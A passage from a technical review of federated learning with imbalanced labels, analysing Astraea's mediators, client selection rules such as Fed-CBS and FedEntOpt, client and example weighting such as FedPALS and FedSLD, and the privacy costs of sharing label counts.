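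Astraea actually forms its groups after augmentation, which can change the result. At α = 0.67, the server picks D first because it has the most even mix. If the server then pools the clients' counts, A joins D, and the groups are {A, D} and {B, C}, the best pairing. But if it adds class shares, so that a small client counts as much as a large one, C joins D, and the greedy rule again leads to the poor pairing. The notation P_m + Pᵢ could mean either calculation.

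Grouping can spread the rare classes more evenly between mediators, but only augmentation can make them less rare overall. Every client in the round is assigned to a mediator, so the average of the mediators' mixes, weighted by size, is always the mix of those clients' data together. Because the divergence is a convex function, the same weighted average of the mediators' divergences can't be lower than the divergence of that overall mix. For the raw counts of the four clients, this floor is 0.39, and augmentation at α = 0.67 lowers it to 0.10.

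### Training in sequence

The clients within a mediator don't train in parallel. A round goes as follows:

1. The server sends the current model to every mediator.
2. Each mediator sends it to its first client, which trains it for E passes over its own data and returns it.
3. The mediator sends the returned model to its next client, and so on until all its clients have trained.
4. The mediator may repeat the whole chain. Each repetition is a "mediator epoch", and E_m is their number.
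5. The server averages the mediators' models, weighting each by the number of examples its clients hold.

The published pseudocode subtracts the mediators' changes from the old model instead of adding them. This must be a mistake, since subtracting them would move the model away from what the clients had learned.

The chain lets one model learn from several clients' classes before any averaging. If D follows A, the model has trained on all four classes when it reaches the server. But the last client in a chain has the most influence, so the result differs from training on the clients' pooled data. In the previous section's one-parameter example, the first client's best value is 0, the second's is 10, and the best value for both together is 9 because the second has a steeper loss. If a single mediator passes the model back and forth between them, with one step per client, the model settles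 at 9.9 when the steeper client goes last and at 8.9 when it goes first. With five steps per client, it settles at 10 when the steeper client goes last and at 5.9 when it goes first. FedAvg settled at 7.1 with five steps, so a chain can do better or worse than averaging, depending on its order.

For a classifier, the equivalent danger is that the model forgets the classes of earlier clients. *Data Heterogeneity and Forgotten Labels in Split Federated Learning* (2025) therefore recommends using label counts to group similar clients, the opposite of Astraea's approach, so that the model changes little as it moves from one client to the next. Its setting differs, though, because each group trains its own final part of the model. If Astraea grouped similar clients, each mediator would return a complete model that could recognize only a few classes.

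### How much accuracy improved

Duan and colleagues tested Astraea on the larger letter-frequency dataset and on an imbalanced version of CINIC-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, which they divided among 100 clients. The largest reported gains over FedAvg were 5.59 points on EMNIST and 5.89 on CINIC-10.

On EMNIST, most of the improvement came from the mediators. Augmentation alone gained 1.28 points at α = 0.83, while adding mediators at α = 0.67 raised accuracy from 73.77% to 78.57%. On CINIC-10, augmentation alone gained 4.12 points. Mediators without augmentation gained only 1.61 points on EMNIST, and accuracy declined after 200 rounds there and after 40 on CINIC-10. Duan and colleagues attribute the decline to overfitting, where a model learns its training examples too closely, and conclude that the two remedies work best together. The floor on the divergence suggests another reason,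 since without augmentation even the best groups have too few examples of the rare classes.

Astraea's gain over FedAvg depends partly on how FedAvg was set up. In the motivating test, FedAvg with 25 clients per round and ten local passes reached 75.40% accuracy on the same EMNIST dataset, only 3.17 points below Astraea's 78.57%.

Mean divergence from an even mix fell from 0.550 for single clients to 0.498 with augmentation, and to 0.125 when mediators were also used. Combining clients makes their data more even whatever rule the server uses, so the drop to 0.125 can't all be credited to the greedy rule. In the four-client federation, for example, the mean divergence is 0.67 for single clients and 0.47 for random pairs.

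No test of Astraea in 2019 used randomly formed mediators. Adding mediators changes the mix of classes each model trains on, but it also makes clients train in sequence, and with two mediator epochs each client trains twice per round. Any of these changes could have produced the gain.

### Random groups as a control

Zaccone, Rizzardi and colleagues (2022), in *Speeding up Heterogeneous Federated Learning with Sequentially Trained Superclients*, ran the missing comparison on a similar system called FedSeq. It also trains clients in sequence within groups and then averages the groups. In the hardest setting, where each client had a single class, they obtained these accuracies:

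| Dataset | FedAvg | Random groups | Greedy groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 71.41% | 81.90% | 82.21% |
| CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 46.39% | 45.97% |

Random groups achieved 10.5 of the 10.8 points gained on CIFAR-10, and did slightly better than greedy groups on CIFAR-100. With less extreme skew, greedy groups did better by 0.1 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.9 on CIFAR-100. Zaccone and colleagues explain that 50 clients held each CIFAR-10 class, so a random group was unlikely to contain only clients with the same class.

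This is good evidence that sequential training can account for most of the improvement, but it isn't a direct test of Astraea. FedSeq had no true label counts, so it estimated each client's mix of classes by training a model on that client's data and checking its predictions on a few public images. Errors in these estimates would make the greedy groups worse. The pooled data were also balanced, so random groups already tended towards an even mix. In a federation with rare classes, random groups would tend towards the same skew as the pooled data.

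Zeng, Li and colleagues (2022) got the opposite result in a second comparison, *Heterogeneous Federated Learning via Grouped Sequential-to-Parallel Training*, which used 368 clients with handwritten characters from FEMNIST. With sequential training in random groups, the model learned quickly but ended up about as accurate as with FedAvg. Grouping the clients by their label counts instead raised accuracy by 6 points. Their method sorts clients into equal-sized clusters with similar counts, then builds each group by drawing one client at random from every cluster. They wrongly cite Astraea as an example of random grouping, when it actually groups clients by their label counts.

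In the same experiment, the count-based groups had a median difference in class mix 82% lower than that of single clients and 41% lower than that of random groups. Random grouping alone must therefore have reduced the difference by about 69%. But in this case the further reduction from count-based grouping improved accuracy substantially.

It isn't clear why the two results disagree, but the order of the clients may be one reason. FedSeq shuffles the clients in each group every round. Zeng and colleagues found that training with fixed groups eventually led to overfitting, even when the groups were well balanced, and suspected that the model was learning the clients' order. Their full method, FedGSP, forms new groups and a new order every round. It also starts with a few long chains and gradually moves to many short ones, so training becomes less sequential and more parallel as the model improves.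 FedGSP reached 85.4%, compared with 80.1% for FedAvg. The 2019 pseudocode for Astraea includes no reshuffling.

Other work supports the view that training clients in sequence matters in itself. Li and Lyu (2023) proved in *Convergence Analysis of Sequential Federated Learning on Heterogeneous Data* that, when clients' data differ, training them in one long chain has better convergence guarantees than training them in parallel. *Sharp Bounds for Sequential Federated Learning on Heterogeneous Data* (Li and Lyu, 2024) added matching lower bounds for convex problems and found that the advantage holds at least when the differences are fairly large. These guarantees don't depend on forming balanced groups.

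Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2024) also picked clients at random in *Learning by imitating the classics*. Each client in turn updates the model with one batch, and the server combines several of these chains every few steps. This improved on FedAvg by up to 9.51 points on CIFAR-10 and 3.91 on Tiny-ImageNet. Training on one batch per client also gives the model less time to forget what it learned from earlier clients than Astraea's full passes do.

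The clearest evidence for the greedy rule comes from a test without mediators. *Dubhe* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2021) used the rule to pick 20 of 8,962 clients for each round, starting from a random one. On FEMNIST's 52 classes of letters, accuracy was 31.0% with random clients and 37.4% with the greedy rule. Sequential training can't explain that gain, because the clients trained in parallel. The floor doesn't apply either, because the server could leave out clients whose data would have made the mix less even. However, choosing clients with the rule added 169% to the running time with 8,962 clients, compared with 13% with 1,000.

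Together, these tests suggest that counts help Astraea more when they are used to choose which clients take part or which classes to augment than when they are used only to divide a fixed set of clients into groups. Zeng and colleagues' result is the main reason not to dismiss the grouping altogether.

### Balanced groups without long chains

Some later systems also form balanced groups, as Astraea does, but train them differently. *Data Heterogeneity-Robust Federated Learning via Group Client Selection in Industrial IoT* (2022) picks a few devices from each local network so that their combined data has the desired mix. The devices then train in parallel and average their models after every step. By the one-step equivalence, this matches central training on the group's data, so the model doesn't favor the last client or forget earlier ones, as it can when clients train in turn. But the devices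 must communicate after every step, which is more practical for machines in the same factory than for phones.

*Stratify* (Wong, Lim and Chan, 2025) goes further by scheduling the classes themselves. The server makes a shuffled list in which every class appears equally often. For each entry, it picks a client that has that class, and the client updates the model with one example. In the four-client federation, every turn for class 4 would go to D, while turns for class 2 could go to any client. The model is never trained for a full pass on one client's skewed data. A second version combines the gradients from a batch of list entries into one update. Wong and colleagues report accuracy close to that of training on i.i.d. clients. Stratify also needs information about clients' labels, but clients disguise the class names and encrypt their counts before sending them.

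### Traffic and time

Passing a model along a chain takes more messages per round than FedAvg, but Duan and colleagues found that Astraea needed so few rounds that it sent less data overall. To reach 75% accuracy on EMNIST, FedAvg sent 1,176 MB, while Astraea with two mediator epochs sent 215 MB, or 81.7% less. The paper's abstract reports a 92% saving, but the detailed results don't explain the higher figure.

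The comparison favours Astraea in one respect, because the 75% target was just above what FedAvg could sustain, and methods take many rounds to reach a target like that. FedAvg reached 75% during training but settled at around 74%. The settings also differed, with FedAvg using 10 clients per round and 20 local passes, and Astraea using 50 clients and one local pass.

If |w| is the size of the model and c the number of clients in a round, Duan and colleagues put the traffic per round at

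FedAvg: 2c|w|
Astraea: 2(⌈c / γ⌉ + c)|w|

where ⌈c / γ⌉ is the number of mediators. With these settings and γ = 10, a round of Astraea costs 5.5 times as much as a round of FedAvg. With one mediator epoch Astraea sent 284 MB in total, so FedAvg must have needed about 23 times as many rounds. The formula has no term for mediator epochs, although each one sends the model to every client again. If the 215 MB left out the second epoch, the true figure would be about 410 MB, which would still be a saving of 65%.

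Rounds also take longer, because clients have to wait for each other. If one pass over a client's data takes time T, a round of FedAvg takes E · T and a round of Astraea takes E_m · γ · E · T. With ten clients per mediator, two mediator epochs and the same number of local passes as FedAvg, an Astraea round is 20 times as long. In the traffic comparison, the rounds happened to be equally long because FedAvg used 20 local passes. Neither formula includes the time spent sending models, which adds up when the model is sent to 20 clients one after another. Storing the augmented images took only about 185 KB per client.

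### The 2021 version

The journal version of Astraea, *Self-Balancing Federated Learning With Global Imbalanced Data in Mobile Systems* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2021), changed augmentation to use Z-scores, which measure how many standard deviations a class's total is from the mean. In the four-client federation, the Z-scores of classes 1 and 4 are 1.23 and −1.10. The journal version also added downsampling, in which clients leave out some examples of common classes. This evens out the mix without making more copies of the few rare examples, but it discards real data, and clients that hold mostly common classes, such as A, would lose the most.

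The new version of Astraea still uses mediators and groups clients by divergence. It gained 4.39 points over FedAvg on imbalanced EMNIST, a smaller gain than in 2019, and 6.51 points on imbalanced CINIC-10, a larger one. The reported saving in traffic was 75%, lower than in 2019.

### Even accuracy is not group fairness

Both test sets had equal numbers of examples from every class, so the gains in overall accuracy are gains in the average of the class accuracies. They don't show how the worst class fared, because Duan and colleagues published accuracy by class only for the motivating test, not for Astraea. The gains also depend on how common each class is where the model is used. In an app that reads English handwriting, letters appear at their English frequencies, and a model trained on the original mix of classes might make fewer mistakes overall.

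Astraea's gains are also not evidence of group fairness. Its greedy rule groups clients using only label counts, so it can't take sensitive attributes into account. Suppose two clinics have identical, balanced class counts, but the sick patients are mostly women at one and mostly men at the other. The rule would not favor putting these clinics in the same mediator, even if together they had equal numbers of sick women and sick men.

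### The cost of reporting profiles

Astraea's clients send their profiles to the server unprotected. *Addressing Class Imbalance in Federated Learning* (2021) argues that this leaks private information and could help attackers. It proposes that the server instead estimate the mix of classes during training. Zhang and colleagues add that a profile can directly reveal a user's tastes, and that attackers can use it to reconstruct training data.

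Augmentation needs only class totals, so a version of Astraea that kept augmentation but assigned clients to mediators at random could use secure aggregation and avoid the worst of the exposure. It would lose little accuracy if FedSeq's results carried over, but nobody appears to have tested it.

Sequential training creates a privacy risk of its own. Secure aggregation can't hide the clients' models from a mediator, because the mediator has to handle each one separately. The mediator can compare the model it sent a client with the one it got back to see exactly what the client changed. The next client in the chain also receives a model that was just trained on the previous client's data.

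The chains are also fragile when the clients are phones. If each phone has a 5% chance of dropping out, a chain of ten has only a 60% chance of finishing. FedAvg can average whichever models come back, but a mediator has to wait for the missing phone or skip it. If it skips the only phone with a rare class, the group is no longer balanced.

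## Choosing and weighting clients by their label counts

A server that has its clients' profiles can rebalance training without altering their data. It can choose which clients to train in each round, or train all of them and adjust the weight of each client's model in the average.

### Choosing a balanced set

*Fed-CBS* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023, a different team from the one behind *Dubhe*) started from a test on MNIST with 100 clients, each holding images of only one or two digits. The test compared training on all 100 clients with training on ten whose combined data had equal numbers of every digit. The ten did about as well as all 100 when the data across all 100 clients were balanced, and better when they were imbalanced.

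Their method, Fed-CBS, looks for such sets automatically. For a set M of clients whose combined data has a share p_y of class y, it measures imbalance by

Q(M) = Σ_y (p_y − 1/B)²

where B is the number of classes. Q is zero for an even mix. Because the shares add up to 1, it equals Σ_y p_y² − 1/B. Each p_y is a weighted average of the clients' own shares, so multiplying out the squares gives

Q(M) = Σⱼ Σₖ nⱼnₖ (Sⱼ · Sₖ) / (Σₖ nₖ)² − 1/B

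Here j and k run over the clients in M, and Sⱼ · Sₖ = Σ_y Sⱼ(y) Sₖ(y) is the inner product of two clients' class shares. The server can therefore compare sets of clients using only client sizes and these products, without the shares themselves. The Kullback-Leibler divergence doesn't split into pairs like this because it contains a logarithm.

In the four-client federation, C · C = 0.46, D · D = 0.54 and C · D = 0.23. All clients are the same size, so Q for C and D together is (0.46 + 0.54 + 2 × 0.23) / 4 − 0.25 = 0.115, the lowest value for any pair. Q for all four clients together is 0.166, so training on C and D alone gives a more even mix of labels than training on everyone. The greedy rule in Astraea also paired C with D. That pairing was a poor way to divide up the four clients, but it is the best choice if only two have to train.

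Finding the best set is hard in larger federations. Choosing 10 clients out of 60 allows about 75 billion sets, and Zhang and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-hard, which means that no efficient exact method is known. Fed-CBS instead adds clients one at a time, at random, with client k's chance proportional to

1 / Q(M ∪ {k})^β

where M is the set so far. The exponent β grows with each addition, so the early picks are loose and the last ones strict. When it makes the first pick of a round, the server also gives a bonus to clients that have seldom taken part.

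At each step, the probabilities have to add up to 1, and the factor that ensures this depends on the earlier picks. Zhang and colleagues don't account for that dependence when they state that the chance of drawing a whole set is proportional to 1 / Q(M)^β, with β at its final value, so their formula is not quite right. With β = 1 for the first client, β = 2 for the second and no bonus, it gives the pair {A, D} a 29% chance and {B, D} 19%, but the procedure draws each about 21% of the time. Their proof that Fed-CBS lowers the average imbalance uses this formula, so it doesn't strictly cover the procedure. In this example the average does fall, from 0.211 for random pairs to 0.163.

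The main experiments used CIFAR-10 and 200 clients. In each round, 60 clients were available and 10 of them trained. The researchers drew the clients' class proportions from a Dirichlet distribution, whose parameter controls how skewed they are. At 0.1, most clients hold mainly a few classes. With this setting, Fed-CBS took an average of 654 rounds to reach 45% accuracy, compared with 951 for random selection and 757 for training all 60 available clients. The average Q was 0.006 for Fed-CBS, 0.082 for random selection and 0.010 for all 60.

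The advantage over using everyone was clearer when the pooled data were imbalanced. In these runs each client held one class, and five of the ten classes were three or five times as common as the rest. The imbalance was either in the whole federation or only in the clients available in each round:

| Where the imbalance was | Ratio | Random ten | All available | Fed-CBS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole federation | 3:1 | 50.99% | 55.17% | 56.86% |
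| Whole federation | 5:1 | 47.36% | 50.93% | 54.94% |
| Available clients | 3:1 | 50.81% | 54.01% | 57.71% |
| Available clients | 5:1 | 48.33% | 50.42% | 57.99% |

These figures are the highest accuracy reached during training, measured on a test set with equal numbers of each class. They support choosing clients by class mix when an even mix is the target. The ranking could differ on data with the federation's own class mix.

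The theory in *Fed-CBS* has the same target, since it gives every class equal weight in the loss. Its convergence bound includes a term that is proportional to the average Q and doesn't shrink with more rounds. The bound holds only if the average Q is below a threshold, which is at most 0.033 with ten classes. Random selection has an average Q of 0.082, so the bound doesn't apply to it.

### Hiding the profiles behind encryption

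Zhang and colleagues wanted the server to have the products without the profiles. They outline a protocol with homomorphic encryption and a third party called the selector:

1. The selector creates a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt, and keeps the matching private key.
2. Each client encrypts its class shares with the public key and sends them to the server.
3. The server multiplies the encrypted shares to get an encrypted table of products, which it passes to the selector.
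4. The selector decrypts the table, chooses the clients and tells the server which ones they are.

The server handles every profile but can't decrypt any of them, while the selector can decrypt but receives only the products. The scheme fails if the two cooperate, because the server could pass the encrypted profiles to the selector. The paper only sketches the scheme and leaves the detailed design to future work.

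The selector can't work out the profiles from the products alone. Swapping each client's class 1 share with its class 4 share would leave all the products unchanged, as would any other rotation of the profiles. Zhang and colleagues use this to prove that exact recovery is impossible.

The proof still allows the selector to learn a lot. A client's product with itself is 1 only if the client holds a single class, and two clients have a product of 0 only if they have no class in common. In the experiments with one class per client, every product would be 0 or 1, so the selector could group all the clients by class without knowing the classes' names.

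A dishonest client could help the selector learn which classes other clients hold. If a client cooperating with the selector reports that all its data belong to class 4, its shares are (0, 0, 0, 1), and its product with any other client equals that client's share of class 4, which is 0.1 for D. With one such client for each class, the selector would have every client's full profile.

### Greedy selection with a waiting period

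Lutz, Steidl and colleagues (2024), in *Boosting Federated Learning with FedEntOpt*, use a simpler rule. Clients send their counts once, before training. In each round the server picks one client at random, then keeps adding whichever client gives the combined counts the highest entropy:

H(P) = −Σ_y p_y log₂ p_y

Entropy is highest, at log₂ B, when all B classes are equally common. With natural logarithms, the divergence from an even mix is D(P‖U) = ln B − H(P), so maximising entropy is the same as minimising divergence. FedEntOpt therefore uses the same greedy step as Astraea, applied to pooled counts.

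FedEntOpt adds a buffer, a list of recently chosen clients that the server must skip. Without one, the rule would overuse clients with rare classes. If the server trains two of the four clients per round and starts with A, B or C, it adds D. If it starts with D, it adds C, so D would train in every round. With a buffer that holds the last two clients, the server has to alternate between two pairs, and each client trains in half the rounds.

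In the experiments, 10 of 100 clients trained in each round, and the best buffer held 50 or 70 clients, depending on the kind of skew. With those sizes, a client could take part in at most one round in six or one in eight, respectively, compared with an average of one in ten. The buffer therefore gives the rule fairly little scope to select some clients more often than others.

Lutz and colleagues report that FedEntOpt reached 52.80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with Dirichlet parameter 0.1. FedAvg, the best of the eight methods they compared it with, reached 46.61%. The lead was smaller with less extreme skew. At parameter 0.2, FedEntOpt reached 56.10% and SCAFFOLD 56.07%. With two classes per client, FedEntOpt reached 53.54% and FedAvg 51.58%. In their abstract, Lutz and colleagues cite gains of over 40% from combining FedEntOpt with other methods, but the only gain that large came with FedNova,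 which on its own had stayed at 10%, no better than guessing among ten classes.

Selecting clients by their label counts can perform far worse than selecting them at random. In one comparison with random selection, the selection step from *Addressing Class Imbalance in Federated Learning*, which also aims for a low divergence, reached only 34.76% at parameter 0.1. Lutz and colleagues suspect that the model overfitted to a subset of the clients.

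Client selection still worked well with some noise in the counts. With Laplace noise at ε = 0.5, accuracy in the 0.1 setting was 52.29%, about half a point lower than without noise. This level of noise protects individual images rather than a client's whole dataset. Its standard deviation is 2.8 per class count, and clients held 500 images on average, so the server still learned each client's label counts fairly accurately.

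FedEntOpt assumes that the pooled data are balanced, so an even mix of labels matches both the ideal test mix and the federation's overall mix. In a federation like the four-client example, those two mixes differ, and the server has to choose between them.

### An even mix or the federation's own

Düsing and Cimiano (2025), in *Distribution-Controlled Client Selection to Improve Federated Learning Strategies*, tested both targets. In each round, their server picks ten clients at random and then adds up to five more. It adds the client that brings the combined counts V closest in direction to the target counts T, measured by the cosine distance

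1 − (V · T) / (‖V‖ ‖T‖)

where ‖V‖ is the length of V as a vector. For an even target, this ranks sets of clients exactly as Fed-CBS's Q does.

The two targets can lead to different choices. Suppose the server has picked B and may add one more client. It adds D if the target is even, but C if the target is the federation's own mix. Adding C leaves the round with no examples of class 4.

Düsing and Cimiano simulated 100 clients with MNIST and with CovType, a table of data about forests in two classes. They measured performance by the F1 score, which combines how many of a class's examples the model finds with how often it is right when it predicts that class. A perfect score is 1. These are the results for FedAvg at the strongest skew:

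| Data | Imbalance | Random only | Own mix | Even mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Local | 0.501 | 0.712 | 0.778 |
| MNIST | Global | 0.767 | 0.813 | 0.799 |
| CovType | Local | 0.561 | 0.622 | 0.645 |
| CovType | Global | 0.657 | 0.724 | 0.660 |

The even target worked better under strong local imbalance, and the federation's own mix worked better under strong global imbalance. The second result is surprising because the researchers removed examples only from the training data. The MNIST test set still had about equal numbers of each digit, so an even training mix should have suited it better. With somewhat weaker global imbalance on MNIST, the even target did worse than random selection, at 0.845 compared with 0.890.

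The result also conflicts with the Fed-CBS experiments, where aiming for an even mix of classes helped most when the pooled data were imbalanced. One possible but untested explanation is that this method overuses some clients. If few clients hold the rare classes, a greedy rule with an even target will keep adding those clients, and the method has neither a buffer nor a bonus for clients that have seldom taken part.

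The table also overstates the benefit of using the counts, because the random-only runs trained 10 clients per round and the others trained up to 15. When Düsing and Cimiano added five random clients instead, performance improved, but less than with either target. They ran this check only at moderate skew, so it isn't clear how much of the large gain on MNIST, from 0.501 to 0.778, came from training more clients.

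Düsing and Cimiano's method for protecting clients' profiles can still reveal them. The server uses secure aggregation to get the chosen clients' combined counts and sends these to the remaining clients. Each works out its own distance and reports only that number. But the server repeats this after every addition, so anyone who receives two successive totals can subtract one from the other to get the added client's exact profile. Düsing and Cimiano acknowledge that clients can also lie about their distance to be chosen.

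### Weighting whole clients to match a target

Listo Zec and colleagues give each client a weight instead of selecting some clients and excluding the rest. Their method, FedPALS, is for cases where the server knows the mix of classes where the model will be used but can't share it with the clients. In their example, a group of shops trains a sales model for a new shop. The shops may be willing to share their sales by category with a neutral server, but not with their competitors.

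Let αₖ be client k's weight, with all weights at least zero and adding up to 1. Suppose some choice of weights turns the clients' mixes into the target mix:

T(y) = Σₖ αₖ Sₖ(y) for every class y

The mixes that clients can produce in this way form their convex hull. With three clients, for example, it is the triangle that has their mixes as its corners. If T lies in the hull and label shift holds, the target risk is a weighted average of the clients' losses:

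R_T(w) = Σ_y T(y) ℓ_y(w) = Σₖ αₖ Σ_y Sₖ(y) ℓ_y(w) = Σₖ αₖ Fₖ(w)

If every client takes one step, the server's weighted average is then

Σₖ αₖ (w − η∇Fₖ(w)) = w − η Σₖ αₖ ∇Fₖ(w) = w − η∇R_T(w)

This is the same step that training on the target's own data would produce. Real clients have only samples, so the two steps are equal on average, which is why the update is called unbiased. The proof covers only a single step. If clients take several, their models drift apart after the first, and reweighting the results no longer gives the target's gradient. Listo Zec and colleagues still let clients make a full pass over their data and found that this worked well in their tests.

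The convex-hull condition often fails. In the four-client federation, no weights can produce an even mix of classes. Only D has examples of class 4, and they make up 10% of its data, so even a weight of 1 for D gives class 4 a 10% share instead of 25%. Targets with missing classes are also difficult to match. To exactly match a target without class 4, the server would have to give D a weight of zero and lose two thirds of the class 3 examples.

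FedPALS therefore looks for weights that come close. It also takes into account that uneven weights waste data, using the effective sample size, here 1 / Σₖ (αₖ² / nₖ). The server minimises

Σ_y (T(y) − Σₖ αₖ Sₖ(y))² + λ Σₖ αₖ² / nₖ

The first term is the squared distance to the target, and the second is λ divided by the effective sample size. The second term is smallest when αₖ / nₖ is the same for every client, so as λ grows, the weights approach nₖ / n and FedPALS approaches FedAvg. If several sets of weights match the target exactly, FedPALS with a very small λ selects the one with the largest effective sample size.

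For the four clients and an even target, the weights are:

| λ | A | B | C | D | Share of class 4 | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 57% | 43% | 4.3% | 979 |
| 50 | 20% | 0% | 33% | 47% | 4.7% | 1,359 |
| 500 | 21% | 21% | 25% | 33% | 3.3% | 1,929 |
| No limit (FedAvg) | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 2.5% | 2,000 |

D gets less than half the weight even at λ = 0, because 70% of its data is class 2 and more weight would make that class too common. The closest that weighting clients can get to an even mix is 34% class 1, 47% class 2, 14% class 3 and 4% class 4. Weighting individual examples by T(y) / S(y) gives an exactly even mix here, but the effective sample size drops to 553 and the clients have to know the weights.

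### How well client weights worked

On CIFAR-10, Listo Zec and colleagues gave ten clients three classes each, trained on nine of the clients and used the tenth as the target. FedAvg averaged 44.0% accuracy and FedPALS 65.6%. An "oracle" version of FedAvg, trained on clients with the target's label mix, averaged 85.5%, so FedPALS closed about half the gap. Accuracy varied a lot between the eight runs, with a standard deviation of 10 points for FedPALS and 8 for FedAvg.

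This test suits FedPALS particularly well because the target has only three of the ten classes. A server given the target's class proportions can favour clients with those classes and produce a model that seldom predicts the others. When every client and the target had all ten classes, the methods performed about equally.

The second test used PACS, a set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. Each of three clients lacked one class, and one client had only a tenth as much data as the others. The target lacked the same class as the small client, so that client's label mix was the most similar to the target's, but FedAvg gives it only about 5% of the weight. FedPALS reached 86.0% accuracy, compared with 73.4% for FedAvg and 90.5% for the oracle. FedPALS did best at λ = 0, and its accuracy fell to 77.3% at the largest λ tried. Accuracy was still 81.4% with heavy noise added to the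 target mix, so the mix didn't have to be exact.

FedPALS's advantage over FedAvg nearly disappeared on iWildCam, the set of wildlife-camera photographs for which label shift may not hold. With 100 clients, FedPALS did best at the largest λ, the setting closest to FedAvg, where its F1 score was 0.21, compared with 0.20 for FedAvg. At λ = 0 it scored 0.13. Giving some cameras little weight wastes photographs of rarely photographed species. The best score, 0.23, came from combining FedPALS with FedProx, a method that keeps clients' models from moving far from the shared one.

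The value of λ matters, but the theory doesn't determine it. Listo Zec and colleagues tried a few values that gave different effective sample sizes and compared the models on held-out data. For CIFAR-10 and PACS, this data had the target's class mix. A server operator without labelled data of that kind would have to guess λ.

### Weighting examples inside the local loss

If clients may know the federation's class mix, they can weight their own examples. Luo and Wu (2021), in *FedSLD*, propose this for hospitals, which they assume can share their class counts. The server adds up the counts and sends every client the pooled shares S(y). For each batch, a client works out the batch's own class shares p(y) and multiplies the loss on each example of class y by

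p(y) / S(y)

The server then averages the models exactly as in FedAvg. Clients use only the pooled shares, so secure aggregation could supply these shares without exposing any hospital's profile.

Luo and Wu want each class to contribute to the local loss in proportion to its share of the whole federation's data. However, both their equation and their pseudocode divide a class's local share by its pooled share, which has the opposite effect. At client A, a typical batch is 80% class 1 and 20% class 2, while the pooled shares are 50% and 40%. The weights are therefore 1.6 for class 1 and 0.5 for class 2, and class 1's share of the weighted batch rises from 80% to 93%. Inverting the fraction would give weights of 0.625 and 2, and a weighted batch with 56% class 1 and 44% class 2, in line with the pooled data.

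Neither the published weights nor the inverted ones preserve the pooled mix. If each of the four clients takes one step, the published weights raise class 4's share of the total from 2.5% to 7.0%, because they are largest for classes that only a few clients hold. The inverted weights would reduce it to 0.8%, because only D would contribute class 4, and only at the class's pooled share. Weights that are the same at every client, such as T(y) / S(y), avoid this side effect.

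Luo and Wu tested FedSLD with 12 clients, all of which trained in every round. In the split they consider more realistic, each client had examples of every class but far more of some than others. FedSLD's accuracy on CIFAR-10, averaged across clients, was 37.48%, compared with 32.07% for FedAvg. On two sets of medical images, the gains were 2.4 and 1.2 points. With two classes per client, FedSLD did slightly worse on CIFAR-10, at 50.81% compared with 51.50% for FedAvg.

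Some of FedSLD's gains may come from larger training steps rather than from rebalancing. The published weights average more than 1 on a skewed client, so FedSLD takes larger steps there than FedAvg does at the same learning rate. A client with 80% of one CIFAR-10 class and 1% of each of the others would take steps roughly eight times as large. Accuracy below 40% suggests that the models were still far from fully trained, so larger steps alone might have helped. Luo and Wu used one learning rate for all methods, so their comparison can't separate the effect of larger steps from that of rebalancing.

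### Who loses when the server favours some clients

Choosing or weighting clients changes the objective as well as the speed of training. If client k takes part more often or gets more weight, its loss counts for more. The table shows how often each client would train if the server used two clients per round:

| Rule | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Greedy, even target, no buffer | 25% | 25% | 50% | 100% |
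| Fed-CBS without the bonus | 32% | 39% | 52% | 77% |
| Greedy, even target, buffer of two | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Greedy, federation's own mix | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

D does most of the training under the rules that favour it. If D is a phone, this uses battery and mobile data, and each extra model it sends gives someone another chance to learn about its owner.

Under label shift, A and B can benefit from training they don't take part in, because examples of classes 1 and 2 at C and D look like their own. But they might still get a worse model, because it learns a different mix of classes. For example, if an image fits classes 1 and 2 equally well, a model trained on the pooled data predicts class 1, which is more common, and is right for about 80% of such images at A. With FedPALS weights at λ = 0, class 2 is more common, so the model predicts class 2 and is right for only about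 20% of them. At D, which has no class 1, accuracy on these images rises from 0% to 100%. A could correct this by adjusting the model's predictions using its own class shares.

If label shift doesn't hold, the loss is harder to repair. When A's images of class 1 look different from everyone else's, a server that gives A no weight produces a model trained without any images like them. The server can't detect this problem from the class counts.

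*Who Trains Matters* describes correcting for uneven participation by dividing each client's update by the probability that the client takes part, so that the sum of the updates matches, on average, the sum for the whole population. But this would undo any rebalancing that the server intended, and the correction is impossible for clients whose probability is zero. Where the weights remain wrong, the paper's bound for strongly convex losses includes an error that more rounds don't remove. This error grows with the square of the weighting error and with the differences between clients' gradients.

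There is little direct evidence on which clients gain and which lose. The accuracy figures for Fed-CBS, FedEntOpt and FedPALS come from a single test set or target client, so they can't show how the model performed for clients the server passed over. Luo and Wu did measure accuracy for individual clients. On CIFAR-10, the average of the clients' accuracies rose by 5.4 points, while accuracy on all their test data combined rose by 2.3, which suggests that clients with less data gained the most. The spread in accuracy between clients also narrowed on two of the four datasets.

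*Diversity-Aware Client Selection for Communication Efficient Federated Learning* (Halleryd, Sinaei and colleagues, 2026) measured how evenly three selection rules, none of which used label counts, spread participation when 15% of clients trained in each round. Models generalised better when contributions were diverse and balanced than when selection was biased. This agrees with the benefit Lutz and colleagues attribute to their buffer, and it suggests that protecting clients from neglect need not reduce accuracy.

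A server can also favour the clients that the model currently serves worst. *FedLECC* (2026) groups clients with similar label mixes, prioritises the groups with the highest average loss, and picks clients within them by their own loss. But loss alone is an unreliable basis for choosing clients. Zhang and colleagues found that picking the clients with the highest loss beat random selection when the pooled data was imbalanced. When the pooled data was balanced but individual clients were strongly skewed, it was slower than random selection and chose less even sets of clients.

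## Weighting examples by group and label before training

Reweighing uses group-and-label counts, instead of label counts alone, to weight each training example. Kamiran and Calders proposed it in 2012 for data held in one place. *Mitigating Bias in Federated Learning* (Abay, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) adapted it to federated learning. The team worked at IBM and had in mind companies and their branches, such as a bank with offices in several countries. According to Salazar and colleagues, the first papers on group fairness in federated learning also date from 2020.

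### The formula

Let N(s, y) be the number of examples from group s with label y. N(s) is the total for the group, N(y) the total for the label and N the number of all examples. Each example from group s with label y gets the weight

W(s, y) = N(s) N(y) / (N · N(s, y))

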